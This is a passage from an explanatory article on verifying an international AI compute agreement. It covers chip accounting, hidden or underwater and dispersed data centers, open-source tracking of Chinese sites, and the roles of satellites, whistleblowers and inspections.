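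Negotiators may also have to lower the limit over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

### Can counting chips limit what is hidden?

Another approach is to count all the AI chips that factories have made and subtract those with known owners. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten try this with data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming companies. The rest, 3.36 million, belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

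Koopmanschap and Barten then say that investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They don't show how they reached that figure. Investigators would have to find owners for another 3.5 million chips, or nearly four-fifths of the remainder. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the number with no known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions", which fits the data better.

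Even if one million is right, it is a very loose upper limit. A million chips could fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 each, or a hundred sites of 10,000. Ruling out a single site of 10,000 chips by subtraction would require a count accurate to within 0.05 percent of world production.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had identified data centers holding 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. More than 12 million chips therefore had a known owner but no known building. Epoch's coverage has since roughly tripled. If the suspected violator is a state, it could use chips that its own companies bought openly, so a known owner doesn't rule out a violation. A company could also resell chips secretly, and the count might still list them under its name.

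Chip accounting would work better under an agreement that gave inspectors access. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each AI chip a unique identifier that inspectors can check against a state's declared inventory. If the factory records were complete, any chip missing from the inventories would be a lead. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors also followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a search for hidden data centers would have to cover only the chips made before the agreement began.

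They consider this feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. China is a partial exception. Horinger runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, so a complete count would probably need Chinese production records as well.

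### Could a state put one underground or underwater?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It estimates that the site would need 150 to 200 megawatts. That is more than 600 times the 0.24 megawatts used by the module that Microsoft ran off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The paper considers a hidden training site of this size possible for a rich state, but only at great cost and with long delays.

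Satellites would be unlikely to find such a site once it was running, because moving seawater would spread the heat too thinly to stand out at the surface. Underwater microphones could pick up its electrical hum from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. The microphones would probably also have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters.

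Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that the site would need. These ships broadcast AIS signals, and if one stopped broadcasting, analysts could look for it with radar, much as they do with tankers. Repairs would also help reveal the site. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. An underwater site would need either a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship. However, a state that finished building before anyone was watching would avoid the risk of being noticed during construction, when that risk is highest.

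Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put a secret data center underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Such sites might be easier to detect in operation than underwater ones, but their construction would attract far less attention. The paper is about the sea, and it makes this judgement briefly at the end, without comparable calculations for sites on land. The judgement is still plausible, because trucks delivering equipment to a factory are much less remarkable than a cable-laying ship. Ground sensors that pick up vibration and sound can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they are no use for a search because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, they have to be near the building.

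A state could also divide the chips among many places. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would need about 6 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt level, and twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips. Training one model across so many sites is slower and more expensive, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government determined to break an agreement would accept the extra cost.

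Dispersal, however, gives investigators more chances to catch the violator. Suppose they have only a 5 percent chance of discovering any one site in a given year. If discoveries are independent, the chance that all 20 sites stay hidden for the year is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. One discovery would probably prompt a much closer search for the rest.

### What have open sources found in China?

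China is the hardest of the important test cases for public research, because it has a large AI industry and publishes less about it than the United States does. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of AI data centers in China, so outsiders can evidently locate some of them. The report is by Strider, an American intelligence company, and SCSP, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness.

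Measuring them in detail has gone more slowly. Of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026, three were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data. Globaia attributes the low number to what open sources can verify and warns that it doesn't show where companies are building. The database may understate China's share only slightly, since 3.5 percent of its sites are Chinese and Epoch attributed 5.5 percent of chips to China in the earlier count. This comparison is rough because one figure counts sites and the other counts chips.

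The best-studied Chinese site is Horinger. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is evidence that researchers can judge the size of a Chinese data center from abroad, but Huawei hadn't hidden the site, and Epoch AI relied partly on the company's disclosures. Even with those disclosures, some of the plans for the site remain unclear. One report says the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI describes this as unconfirmed.

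Open-source researchers have similar gaps in their coverage of the United States. Epoch told 404 Media that some data centers will be "so obscure" that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It also said that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

### What do the verification proposals use satellites for?

Researchers who have designed ways to check compliance with an AI agreement mostly agree that satellite images should help inspectors decide where to go, but they disagree about how much else the images can do.

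Wasil and colleagues are the most optimistic about detection. They list satellites among the methods that one state can use without another's permission, along with whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask. However, reactors at Yongbyon sometimes showed little or no heat while they were running, which is a reason for more caution. Wasil and colleagues also list underground sites and concealed cooling as ways to defeat infrared imaging. They propose combining several imperfect methods so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

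*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite imagery among 15 supplementary verification methods, which it describes as too limited or too easy to evade to verify compliance by themselves. Its six main layers of verification rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers and intelligence officers. Satellite images can still make a violation riskier, because a state that hides a building from satellites usually needs more contractors and workers, any of whom might talk.

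Many people can know about a large AI project. The same paper counts 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers. But a government could choose loyal staff for a secret project and punish anyone who disclosed it, so the paper rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, arguing that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories rather than hundreds or thousands of data centers, most of which contain no AI chips. They would also monitor construction, because each method can catch something the other misses.

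The expected number of false alarms is a reason to start with tips and missing chips and turn to images afterward. Like the informant in the industrial park, a customs record showing thousands of unexplained chips arriving in one region would narrow the search. Analysts could then look at images of a few dozen buildings there, and inspectors could visit the two or three that the analysts couldn't explain. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections for this purpose, like those the treaty banning chemical weapons allows.

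Governments would still have to agree on how many of those visits to allow, and disagreement over a similar question helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have needed inspections, which could also serve as cover for spying. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the number of inspections each government proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI could similarly leave out smaller clusters, which are harder to detect, and limit only those of 100,000 chips or more, but a state could then legally build one of 90,000.
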